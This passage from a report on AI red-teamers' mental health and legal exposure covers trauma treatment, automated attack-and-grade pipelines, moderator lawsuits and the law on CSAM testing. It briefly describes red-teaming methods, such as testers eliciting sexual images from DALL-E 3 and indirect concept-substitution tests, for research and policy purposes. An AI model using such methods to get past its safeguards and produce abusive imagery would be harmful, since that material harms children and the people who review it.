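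*A guided single session intervention to reduce intrusive memories of work-related trauma* describes a randomised trial with healthcare workers. One group briefly recalled the worst visual moment of the memory, learned to imagine turning Tetris blocks before placing them, and played for about 20 minutes. The comparison group listened to a radio programme for 20 minutes. The Tetris group had fewer intrusive memories over the following weeks and at six months, according to PsyPost's *Study finds Tetris-based therapy can ease post-traumatic stress disorder symptoms*.

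The latest trial, *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories* (Beckenstrom, Bonsall and colleagues, 2026), tested a digital version with 99 British healthcare workers who had experienced trauma during the COVID-19 pandemic and had reported at least three intrusive memories in a week. The researchers assigned them in a 2:2:1 ratio to play Tetris as a treatment, listen to music or continue with their usual care. The Tetris and music groups each had one guided session and could then repeat it by themselves.

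After four weeks, people in the Tetris group had about a tenth as many intrusive memories as people who did not have the treatment, according to Particle.news' *Tetris-Based Digital Therapy Cuts Trauma Flashbacks in NHS Staff, Study Finds*. After six months, 70% of the Tetris group had none. The four-week result is stronger evidence because it compares the two groups. Some of the improvement by six months would probably have happened anyway, since intrusive memories often fade with time.

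These people had lived through traumatic events and were having frequent intrusive memories. A red-teamer who keeps seeing a picture that a model generated has a similar symptom from a different cause. UKRI's *Tetris gameplay reduces traumatic flashbacks for health workers* describes an earlier laboratory study, published in 2015, that is closer to the red-teamer's situation. People watched short films of traumatic events, and playing Tetris reduced their intrusive memories. The treatment can therefore work for something a person has only seen on a screen.

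It is less clear whether a visual task would help people who test text. If a tester pictures a scene while reading and the picture keeps coming back, the task might weaken it. If a sentence keeps coming back, or the thought that they are a bad person for having written it, a visual game has no obvious way to interfere. *A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task* reports that verbal tasks have had inconsistent effects in the laboratory and sometimes increased intrusive memories, so a crossword is not a substitute. Red-teamers also tend to go straight from a disturbing output to writing a report about it, and it would be worth testing whether 20 minutes of the visual task in between makes a difference.

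The same review suggests that Tetris is unlikely to work without the other steps. Employers that install the game on testers' computers would give them a pleasant break but not the treatment used in the trials. The red-teamer who told Zhang and colleagues that a game of Tetris was enough after a disturbing picture may have benefited from the distraction or may have felt better anyway. Mihalache and Szostak list visual games among the activities moderators could choose during a break, which is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the games for therapy.

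### What automation removes

Automated red-teaming removes some of the exposure. One language model writes an attack, the model under test replies, and another model grades the reply. The attacking model can use the result to write a better attack, and the software can repeat this thousands of times. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT works this way and can rewrite a prompt in many forms, carry on long conversations and score text or images. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that PyRIT allowed Microsoft's team to move from fully manual testing to testing supported by software.

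People often supply the starting point for automated testing. When OpenAI tested its image generator DALL-E 3, human testers found ways to obtain sexual images and pictures of self-harm. The company then had GPT-4 write many more requests of the same kind, and a GPT-4 grader checked whether the system refused them or made them safe. Ahmad and colleagues expect such methods to reduce the time people spend reviewing undesirable content.

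Automating attacks and grading should help with guilt as well as exposure. A person who writes one attack and leaves the next 5,000 to a machine spends much less time thinking like an abuser, and nobody has to read replies that software can grade reliably. In early 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues still needed specialists to grade answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Models have become far more capable since then, so machines can probably grade more of this material now, but the 2026 weapons study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights relied on 67 human experts.

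People also have to check the automated graders. They compare their own judgements on a sample of replies with the software's, and they settle cases where its confidence is low or its answers vary between runs. They also have to look for harms that nobody has defined yet, because a grader needs instructions about what to find.

The work that remains after automation may be more unpleasant per hour, as Pendse and colleagues warn. Suppose a tester used to read 200 replies a day, 20 of them harmful. Software now discards the replies it classifies as harmless and sends the tester 200 flagged replies a day, 160 of them harmful. The tester works the same hours and reads the same number of replies, but sees eight times as many harmful ones. An employer could prevent this by sending the tester only 20 flagged replies a day and assigning other work for the remaining time. Employers should therefore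 count the harmful items each tester sees as well as the hours worked.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses "human infrastructure" to mean the employees, contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers on whom red-teaming depends. It argues that automation should make these people better at their work instead of mainly making testing faster, and that relying on it too heavily can take away their control over how they test. Describing testing as automated may also make the remaining workers easier to overlook, and a manager who believes that software does the testing may see no reason to pay for counselling.

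This is a good reason to report how many people are still involved, but a poor reason to have them read material that a machine could grade. Some of the workers interviewed by Zhang and colleagues welcomed automation because it would reduce their exposure, and the researchers found no sign that workers feared losing their jobs to it. A developer could automate as much as possible and still publish how many people review the results, who employs them and how much harmful material they see.

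### Companies' commitments and workers' experience

Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in November 2024, describe mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent as crucial for protecting testers. Bullwinkel and colleagues, writing for Microsoft two months later, say that testers need mental health support and ways to disengage, and that Microsoft's team draws on research into wellbeing. Neither paper gives a maximum number of hours, a rate of pay or the share of testers who use the support. The table compares these commitments with what workers have told researchers.

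| Commitment | Company | What workers have described |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health resources | OpenAI, Microsoft | A red-teamer said that wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors" |
| Informed consent | OpenAI | A content worker called their team's current job advert "absurdly vague" |
| Fair pay | OpenAI | A crowdworker reported earning about $12.50 an hour, while several thought $30 to $50 would be fair |
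| Ways to disengage | Microsoft | A crowdworker finished a task that distressed them because they could not skip the worst parts |

These accounts show how a commitment can leave people out. A company may provide excellent counselling for its own staff while an outside vendor's employees do the same testing without it. The accounts do not show that either company broke its commitment, because Zhang and colleagues kept employers anonymous and the crowdworkers were doing several kinds of content work on different platforms. The Chinese testers interviewed by Ren and colleagues consistently said their organisations did not acknowledge the psychological toll of the work at all.

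Some of the task designers who spoke to Qian and colleagues were willing to pay more for work involving harmful content, but one feared that the money would attract people who would otherwise have avoided it. Another suggested not advertising the extra pay, which would reduce the temptation but leave workers to decide without knowing what the job paid. It would be fairer to offer equally well-paid work without harmful content, so that nobody has to accept distressing material to earn the higher rate. The platform executive in the study proposed something close to this, letting workers choose between one harmful question and several harmless ones for the same pay. This would work only on platforms with enough harmless tasks to offer.

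At the DEF CON convention in 2024, red-teamers at Meta asked the audience to "be kind to your red teams". Developers could let outsiders check how they treat red-teamers by publishing their limits on exposure, stating whether contractors receive the same support as employees, and reporting how many testers use that support. They would need to combine the figures for small teams so that nobody could work out who had seen a counsellor.

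## Contracts, confidentiality and employers' liability for psychological injury

A red-teamer's contract affects how easily they can refuse a disturbing task and who pays if the work makes them ill. An employee, a vendor's worker, a crowdworker and a volunteer could all develop depression after reading the same output, but only some of them would have paid leave or insurance. The main lawsuits over this kind of injury have come from content moderators and people who prepare training data for AI models, and these cases give some idea of how a court might treat a red-teamer's claim.

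### Four kinds of contract

The table gives the usual position in the United States, although much depends on the state and the employer. Workers' compensation is insurance that pays for treatment and part of the lost wages of people injured at work. They don't have to prove that the employer was at fault.

| Tester | Refusing a task | Health cover and sick pay | Claim for psychological injury |
|---|---|---|---|
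| Developer's employee | Can ask for other work but may risk dismissal | Usually both | Workers' compensation, usually instead of suing the employer |
| Vendor's employee | Same, and the vendor may fear losing its client | Depends on the vendor | Workers' compensation through the vendor, and possibly a suit against the developer |
| Crowdworker or other contractor | Can decline but loses the pay | Usually neither | A suit or private arbitration |
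| Volunteer | Can stop at any time | Usually neither | A suit, unless a signed waiver prevents it |

Volunteers are the freest to refuse work but have the least protection if they are hurt. Employees generally have more protection but less freedom to refuse, since most American employers can dismiss someone who turns down an assignment. British law protects workers who stop work because they reasonably believe they are in serious and imminent danger. This may not cover harm that builds up over months of reading abuse, which can be serious without seeming imminent.

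Sick leave and health cover may be of little use to a vendor's employees. Moderators in Nairobi who reviewed Facebook content through outsourcing firms had medical cover of about 50,000 Kenyan shillings (roughly $390) for hospital and outpatient care combined, according to court papers described in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026). One Kenyan moderator quoted in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) said that supervisors sometimes told people applying for sick leave to come to the office.

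Vendor staff can also lose their jobs when the client leaves. In 2025 the Canadian firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona, citing the end of its moderation contract with Meta. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of them had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. A small union is now asking a court to cancel the layoffs, which it calls retaliation. The dispute is about pay and dismissal, not illness, but a red-teamer at a vendor might reasonably hesitate to complain about distress if the client could switch vendors.

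### What an NDA covers

An NDA for red-teaming usually covers the model's unreleased abilities, the prompts that got past its safeguards, the model's replies and the developer's methods, and may also cover the client's name. Developers have good reason to protect most of this, because a working attack could help someone misuse the model before the developer fixes it. But some agreements are so broad that testers can't tell whether they may tell a partner why they are sleeping badly.

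Former workers at Sama, one of the outsourcing firms in Nairobi, describe such an agreement. In a suit reported in August 2026, 30 of them asked a Kenyan court to declare their NDA void. They had labelled images, audio and video for Meta's AI, including footage from its camera glasses. One says that the first day's tasks were all sexual, that the job description had not mentioned this, and that Sama responded to a protest by issuing an NDA. According to Muthoni, the agreement bound workers even after it had ended, and an exit form barred them for five years from disclosing anything about the company or their work.

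Odongo reports that many moderators avoided therapy because they could not tell a therapist what was causing their symptoms. Faith Nafula Atsango, a counselling psychologist, observed that confidentiality also made it hard for them to explain their condition to family and friends. An NDA could isolate red-teamers in the same way.

If their contract allows it, testers can share their feelings in ordinary conversation without sharing their findings. A tester could tell a friend about spending the week pretending to be a stalker, and about feeling ashamed of doing it well, without naming the model or describing a prompt. But a clause that forbids disclosing anything about the work could cover even that remark, and few testers would want to risk a lawsuit over it.

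This distinction is harder to apply in therapy, because a psychologist treating an intrusive memory may need to know what was in the picture, and a tester's guilt may make no sense without the prompt that caused it. But therapists already have a professional duty of confidentiality, so a developer would lose little by letting testers speak to them freely. An NDA could name doctors, therapists and lawyers as exceptions, let members of a project talk to each other, and state that testers may discuss their own health with anyone. It could not exempt weapons information covered by secrecy laws, because a company can't waive those laws by contract.

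American labour law protects most private-sector employees who discuss their working conditions with each other, even if their NDA forbids it, but it does not protect independent contractors.

Confidentiality can also make it harder to bring a claim. Selena Scola, who sued Facebook in 2018, left details of what she had seen out of the complaint because of her NDA. In Kenya, Facebook and Sama asked a court to stop the former moderator Daniel Motaung from speaking publicly about his case, arguing that interviews could prejudice it. About 80 nonprofit organisations publicly supported him, according to Toussaint Nothias of New York University.

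### What an injured worker has to prove

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by not taking reasonable precautions, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is of a kind for which courts award damages.

An Australian case shows how an employer can be liable for psychological injury to a person whose job is to study disturbing material. Zagi Kozarov developed PTSD and depression while working as a solicitor in a public prosecutors' unit in Victoria that handled sexual offences, many of them against children. In *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022), the High Court of Australia found that the nature of the work had put her employer on notice of the risk from the start, so it should have acted without waiting for her to show signs of illness. The employer had a written policy on vicarious trauma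 but had not done enough to put it into practice.

To prove causation, Kozarov had to show that proper screening would have revealed the problem and that she would then have agreed to move to other work. An appeal court thought she would have refused. The High Court disagreed and upheld her right to damages, which the trial judge had set at A$435,000.

A red-teamer could make much the same argument about duty, since OpenAI has listed psychological harm among the risks of red-teaming. Breach would be harder to prove, because without research on safe session lengths a court would have little basis for finding that a developer let testers work for too long. A developer that gave no warning or offered no counselling would be easier to criticise.

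Employers rarely know what red-teamers' mental health was like before they started. If a red-teamer becomes ill, the company could therefore blame the illness on earlier depression or a previous job in content moderation. A confidential assessment at the start would give both sides better evidence, but red-teamers would need to know that managers could not see their answers. Even then, a red-teamer bringing a claim would have to show that the precaution the employer failed to take would have helped, and there is little research to rely on.

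English and Australian courts require claimants to have a recognised psychiatric illness, while Canada's Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2017 for serious and lasting mental injuries. A red-teamer who does not meet the criteria for PTSD could still rely on a diagnosis of depression. Someone with moral injury and no diagnosis would have the weakest claim, even if their distress was severe.

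### Workers' compensation for mental injury

Workers' compensation removes the need to prove breach, but many systems treat mental injuries more strictly than physical ones. California requires a diagnosis and proof that events at work were the predominant cause, meaning more than half of all causes combined. The person must also have worked for the employer for at least six months, unless the injury came from a sudden and extraordinary event at work. A red-teamer hired for ten weeks before a model's release would therefore usually not qualify. Florida generally pays no benefits for a mental injury without a physical one.

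In return for providing workers' compensation insurance, employers gain protection from lawsuits. A Californian employee with a claim under this insurance usually cannot sue the employer for negligence or recover damages for pain and suffering, but can still sue another company that contributed to the injury. A red-teamer employed by a vendor may therefore have a claim against the AI developer that the developer's own staff do not have. The developer could argue that it controlled the work closely enough to be the red-teamer's employer too, which would give it the same protection.

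Spain's social security system pays sick workers more, and sooner, if the illness counts as a work accident. For an illness that is not on the official list of occupational diseases, the worker has to show that the job was its only cause. This test looks harder to meet than California's, but in January 2024 a Barcelona court ruled that the mental illness of a moderator at CCC Barcelona Digital Services, the Telus subsidiary that later made the mass layoffs, was a work accident.

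### The 2018 suit against Facebook

Scola reviewed content for Facebook through a staffing company, Pro Unlimited, and said the work gave her PTSD. She sued in San Mateo County, California, in September 2018 and asked for a fund to pay for moderators' medical testing and treatment. She alleged that Facebook had helped write industry standards for protecting moderators and then ignored them. A red-teamer could likewise use a developer's published commitments on mental health as evidence of what the company considered reasonable.

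The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'* mentions that Facebook settled with American moderators in 2020. The company agreed to pay $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered about 11,250 people who had worked for vendors in four states, an average of roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. Everyone was due at least $1,000, which could pay for a medical assessment. People with a diagnosis could claim more for treatment, and those who also proved other losses could seek up to $50,000.

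Facebook also agreed to changes at its vendors, including weekly access to a mental health professional and tools to mute videos or show them in black and white. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Facebook owed a duty of care to moderators employed by its vendors.

### The Kenyan cases

Kenyan courts have come closer to answering that question. Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and interference with union organising. In March 2023, about 185 moderators sued over their dismissal, which followed Meta's decision to close the moderation centre Sama ran for it. They said Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. They are seeking $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

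Meta argues that it did not employ the moderators and that they can't sue it in Kenya. In June 2023 an employment court judge provisionally rejected this and treated Meta as the moderators' principal employer. DW's *Kenya* explains that the judge did so partly because they used Meta's own software and had to meet its performance and accuracy targets. A vendor's red-teamers often work similarly, testing through the developer's system and grading replies by its rules. The judge's reasoning could therefore help them too, although courts in other countries do not have to follow it.

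In the same interim decision, the court ordered Meta to provide proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care. After mediation failed, the moderators asked the court to hold Meta in contempt, but it refused in December 2023. A court can order treatment early in a case, but the order can still be hard to enforce.

Meta lost an appeal over jurisdiction in September 2024, which allowed both cases to go to trial, but the delays have continued. The employment court postponed rulings planned for 12 February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). In April it ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify in the combined cases (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). The dispute was still open in November, when *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) described a rights group's call for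 compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

As evidence of causation, the moderators have medical reports on more than 140 people from Ian Kanyanya, who heads mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. He diagnosed severe PTSD, anxiety and depression, and concluded that moderating Facebook content was the main cause. The reports are more direct evidence about these workers than a survey would be. But Kanyanya examined the moderators after they had left the job, so Meta can still question how ill they were before they started.

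Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say they employed professionals to look after moderators' mental health. Sama did not answer Odongo's questions about the newer allegations from its data workers, who are seeking 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) in their own suit against Sama and Meta.

Sama may not be able to pay much even if the workers win. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the company is winding down and selling its assets, and cites a letter to creditors in which Sama blames lawsuits. A worker with a judgment against Sama alone would have to compete with its other creditors for whatever remains. The ruling on whether Meta was an employer may therefore decide whether any worker receives compensation.

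### The suit by Scale AI's contractors

The American case closest to red-teaming is *Schuster v. Scale AI*. Scale AI uses contractors, known as taskers, to produce training data for AI developers. On 17 January 2025, a group of taskers sued Scale and two related firms, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem, in federal court in Northern California. According to Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*, they allege negligence and unsafe working conditions, and say the companies did not accurately disclose how disturbing the material would be.

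Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content* notes that the taskers claim moral injury as well as depression, anxiety and PTSD. The moral injury claim would matter to red-teamers if it succeeded, because guilt about writing abusive text may not lead to a diagnosis. The court was still considering the case when the law firm wrote about it. Scale AI has replied that it warns contractors about sensitive content, lets them opt out at any time and offers wellness programmes.

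Those replies could help the company argue that it committed no breach, provided the warnings were specific and taskers could opt out without losing work. Many online platforms also require contractors to settle disputes in private arbitration and give up class actions, which could keep a claim like this from reaching a jury.

In a separate suit from December 2024, Steve McKinney accused Scale AI of misclassifying its taskers as independent contractors and underpaying them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024). The complaint also alleges that workers had too little time to develop safeguards, including when they drafted possible replies to questions about self-harm and violence. Like red-teamers, these workers wrote sensitive material as well as reading it, but they aimed to give the model good examples rather than to make it fail.

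The two suits could work against each other. If a court decides that taskers are employees, they become eligible for workers' compensation, but Scale AI could then argue that taskers have no right to sue it for negligence.

### Kenyan labellers and OpenAI's chat reviewers

Perrigo (2023) revealed in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that Sama's workers had also labelled toxic text for OpenAI to help make ChatGPT safer. They read passages describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture, and OpenAI used their labels to build a filter that could detect such material. Workers said that counselling was rare and unhelpful, which Sama disputed. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered individual counselling and let people refuse tasks without penalty.

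The labellers' work was closer to moderation than to red-teaming, because they sorted existing text and did not have to adopt a persona or provoke a model. But like most red-teamers they worked with text, and one of them had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. A single account can't show how common such reactions are, but it is a reason not to assume that text is harmless.

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company also has a small team that reads ChatGPT conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others and that can ban accounts. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group has to search millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. A former team member compared the job to reading people's diaries.

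These reviewers do not invent what they read, so they should have less reason to feel guilty about it. But the person in the chat is real and may be about to hurt someone. A red-teamer usually finds a dangerous reply before it has harmed anybody, whereas a chat reviewer may learn that help would come too late. Repeatedly reading about real violence would also meet the definition of a traumatic event more easily than most red-teamers' work, which could help reviewers prove a recognised injury.

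Leaked documents described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) show that some people read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models rather than to look for threats. The chats can include sensitive personal information, and a reader who comes across a user's account of abuse may have had no warning that the work would involve it.

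## Testing for child sexual abuse material when the output is illegal to create or hold

An employer can promise testers counselling and sick pay, but it can't give them permission to break the law. This matters most for people who test whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). If the safeguards fail, the tester has created and stored on a work computer an image that is illegal to create or keep in most countries.

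Developers have good reasons to test whether their models can produce child sexual abuse material. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse, according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026*. In December 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok made and shared a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*. But Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which drew on interviews with 52 people, found that legal risk was hindering this kind of red-teaming at mainstream AI companies.

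### What US law forbids

The US Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that the Constitution protects purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene depictions that applies even if the child does not exist. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious value, so it requires what *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) calls "a contextual judgment". A tester can't make that judgment without seeing the picture, and two juries might disagree about whether the same picture is obscene.

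Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, concludes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not, for example, faked sexual images of teenage girls.

The best-known production offence carries a minimum of 15 years in prison, but it targets people who use a real minor to make sexual images, so it would not normally apply to someone typing a prompt. Producing an obscene synthetic image of a child carries 5 to 20 years. Possessing one, or possessing a sexual picture altered to show an identifiable child, carries up to 10 years, and more if the child is under 12. These laws also punish attempts, so a tester could still be liable if the model refuses the request.

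Federal CSAM law covers only visual material, so it does not apply to a chatbot's written story about abuse. Prosecutors have occasionally used general obscenity law against people who distributed such stories. Red-teamers who test text models still face much less criminal risk than those who test image models, even if what they read is just as upsetting.

The statutory defence that comes closest to helping a tester applies only to possession, not production. The person must have had fewer than three images, promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, and let nobody else see them. A tester who saves the output as evidence, or shows it to a colleague to ask whether it counts as a failure, loses this defence.

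Private possession of obscene material at home has some constitutional protection, which a federal judge in Wisconsin extended to AI-generated images in 2025. The government appealed. Even if the ruling is upheld, it would be a weak legal basis for testing on an employer's servers.

### Why good intentions are not enough

These offences depend mainly on whether people knew what they were making or holding, not on why they wanted it. A tester who deliberately asks a model for an illegal image may have intended, in the legal sense, to obtain it, even if they hoped the model would refuse. A prosecutor would probably choose not to charge a well-meaning tester, but the tester would still risk years in prison if that prosecutor, or a later one, decided otherwise.

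Companies have little legal protection when they test for this material. Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that some states, such as Arkansas, allow adversarial testing under their own possession laws. This conflicts with Mai and colleagues, who list no testing exemption in any state. Either way, a state exemption would not stop a federal prosecution.

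Federal law also requires online services to report any apparent CSAM they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Services don't have to search for this material, but they must keep what they report for a year, and large companies that knowingly fail to report can face fines of up to $1 million. It is unclear whether this duty extends to an image that an employee makes on an internal test system. If it does, a company could have to report its own red-teamer when a test produces such an image.

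The proposed STOP CSAM Act would require platforms to say in their reports when they know that material is AI-generated. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) puts the civil penalty for knowingly omitting this at $50,000 to $250,000. A developer would find it hard to claim it didn't know that an image from its own test was AI-generated.

### Britain's authorised testers

The law in England and Wales is stricter about realistic images. It is a crime to make or possess an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, whether or not the child exists, and prosecutors don't have to prove that it is obscene. Making one carries up to 10 years in prison. Possessing a cartoon or other unrealistic sexual image of a child can also be a crime.

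A legitimate reason is a defence to possessing an image but not to making one. Someone who made an image can argue that doing so was necessary to prevent or investigate crime. This might help a tester, though a prosecutor could reply that indirect tests were available. English courts have also treated knowingly downloading an image as making it, so a grader who opens a colleague's test output could be charged with that more serious offence. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) describes developers as criminally liable even if they create the material for safety testing.

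On 12 November 2025 the UK government proposed a legal route for testing AI models for CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, described the new clauses to the opposition in the House of Lords. Ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to do this testing, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Ministers also promised an expert group to help design safeguards against leaks and to support testers' wellbeing.

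The proposal became section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It allows the Home Secretary or another secretary of state to create defences for authorised people who carry out "technology testing activities". These are activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether technology can create prohibited material, or investigating whether someone built it for that purpose. The words "in connection with" could extend these defences to people who grade or store the images, as well as the person who writes the prompts.

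A defence could apply to many offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing sexual cartoons of children, publishing obscene articles and possessing written guidance on abusing children. The last two can cover text, so they matter to people who test chatbots.

The Act leaves most safeguards to later regulations. These may attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, make breaches punishable by a fine, and impose fees to recover the government's costs. The Act itself does not limit how many images a tester may create, set a deadline for deleting them, or require any psychological support.

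Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but only as a power to make regulations. In November 2026 Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, wrote that the government was still putting the defence into operation. Testers therefore can't rely on it yet.

The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt or possess a tool for generating CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. That offence was not yet in force in the published version of the Act. It would not cover an ordinary image model merely because someone could misuse it. But a red-teamer who retrains a model to test whether its safeguards survive might be adapting it for the forbidden use. The Act protects police work, the intelligence services and the media regulator Ofcom, but has no general exception for researchers, who would need authorisation under section 111.

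### The same test in San Francisco and London

Suppose a company has testers in both cities. Each asks the same unreleased model, without authorisation, for a sexual image of a child. The table shows the main risk for each possible result.

| What the model returns | US federal law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | Possible charge of attempt | Possible charge of attempt |
| A realistic image of an invented child | Crime if obscene | Crime to make or possess |
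| A sexualised photograph of a real child | Crime to possess | Crime to make or possess |
| A cartoon | Crime if obscene | Can be a crime to possess |
| A written story | Outside CSAM law, but obscenity law may apply | Outside the image offences, but obscenity law may apply |

Suppose Britain has finished its regulations and authorised the company's London office. The London tester could run the test and record the result, as long as they kept to the conditions. The San Francisco tester would still be at legal risk, and so would an American colleague who opened the London results in a shared folder. Sending the images could be a separate offence of distribution. The company would have to keep the images in Britain and send the American office only a written result, such as the number of attempts and failures.

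### Bills and rules elsewhere

Mai and colleagues found no US exemption comparable to Britain's as of November 2026. Congress has concentrated on other parts of the problem. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* describes a bill on screening training data, which would not change the law on testing outputs. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill from June, would require chatbot providers to assess risks to children before offering them a chatbot. It would also forbid providers to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that depicts CSAM. These duties would give developers more reason to test, which would make the lack of federal protection for testers a bigger problem.

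Some states also outlaw making tools to generate CSAM. Tennessee punishes people who knowingly produce or possess tools designed to create it, and Texas bans developing AI systems with the sole intent of producing it. Testing an ordinary model should not violate either law, but building a deliberately harmful model for comparison could be riskier.

The European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise CSAM, including realistic images of children who don't exist. It lets them allow defences for scientific or similar purposes but doesn't create one for AI testers, so a tester's position depends on national law. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers and researchers who provide a model in Germany can face criminal liability for what its users generate.

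### Testing without making the image

Because of these laws, developers mostly test indirectly or not at all, according to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. One approach is to test the component concepts separately. If a model can depict both children and nude adults, Thorn advises assuming that it can combine the two.

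Experiments with harmless substitutes support this assumption. Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blond people and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then generate blond people wearing glasses, although the training data contained no such pictures. Crețu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used glasses to stand in for nudity in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They could still get a model to produce a child wearing glasses after filtering about 94% of the images of children out of the training data.

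These results are a good reason not to trust incomplete filtering. They don't show how often a model would produce CSAM, because a real product also has filters that may block a sexual request while allowing one about glasses. A model may also refuse every substitute request and still fail when an offender uses coded language that the testers did not know.

Another method examines a model's internal workings without generating a picture, so investigators don't have to look at any output. Researchers have fed random noise through image models fitted with add-ons, small files that adapt a model to a particular kind of picture, and used the internal signals to identify add-ons specialised for CSAM. But this mainly shows whether someone has adapted a model for abuse, whereas a developer usually wants to know whether users can get past the safeguards on an ordinary model. Mai and colleagues also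 warn that offenders might learn to evade such detectors.

Kale and colleagues suggest checking an image before the model finishes generating it. This could reduce exposure, but it may not remove the legal risk, because US law also covers data that someone could convert into an image.

Developers can also ask for outside help, but the options are limited. Reporting hotlines are allowed to hold CSAM but, according to Kale and colleagues, can't directly assess whether a model generates it. The police can make that assessment, but may lack the money or expertise. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that waiting for feedback from authorised partners slows Thorn's work, and that Thorn would do more red-teaming if the legal risks were clearer.

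### Should the law exempt testers?

Pfefferkorn argues for a narrow federal exemption, because offenders can try anything while testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes a *New York Times* article in which Pfefferkorn adds that the law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. In a partial precedent, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. A similar policy on CSAM would be quicker than legislation, but a new administration could withdraw it.

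The Internet Watch Foundation's chief executive, Kerry Smith, said Britain's plan "could be a vital step" towards making products safe before release. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners thought the plan too weak. The children's charity NSPCC wanted testing to be compulsory, since a developer that doesn't want to know the results can choose not to apply.

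Critics of an exemption worry that an offender could pose as a tester. Pfefferkorn would address this by protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but also independent researchers and volunteers, who are often the most willing to publish embarrassing results. Britain's authorisations could include independent groups if the fees are low enough. Neither approach would stop an authorised employee from abusing their access, so a company would also need to log every request and have someone else check the logs.

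Testing also creates new abuse material. If the material shows a real child, creating it violates that child, and a leak would make this worse. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) rejects the idea that synthetic images are harmless because they have no direct victim. One reason it gives is that offenders use AI to revictimise known survivors. A legal exemption could forbid testers to use pictures of real children, which would remove the worst of this harm but make photo-editing tools harder to test.

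How much illegal material a test creates depends on what the tester wants to find out. Suppose a model produces an illegal image once in every 100 attempts on average. A tester who only wants to know whether the safeguards can fail can stop after the first illegal image, which takes 100 attempts on average. A tester who makes 3,000 attempts to measure the failure rate creates about 30 illegal images. If none of the 3,000 attempts produced one, the tester could be 95% confident that the failure rate for those requests was below about 1 in 1,000. Regulators could allow the first kind of test more readily and require a specific justification for the second.

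More testing would expose more people to the kind of images that have left some moderators with intrusive memories, even if software graded most of the output. An exemption would also remove an employee's simplest reason for refusing the work, which is that it may be illegal. Britain could address this in its regulations by authorising testing only if each tester consents and can withdraw without losing pay or their job.

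## Export control, secrecy and terrorism laws that apply to weapons evaluations

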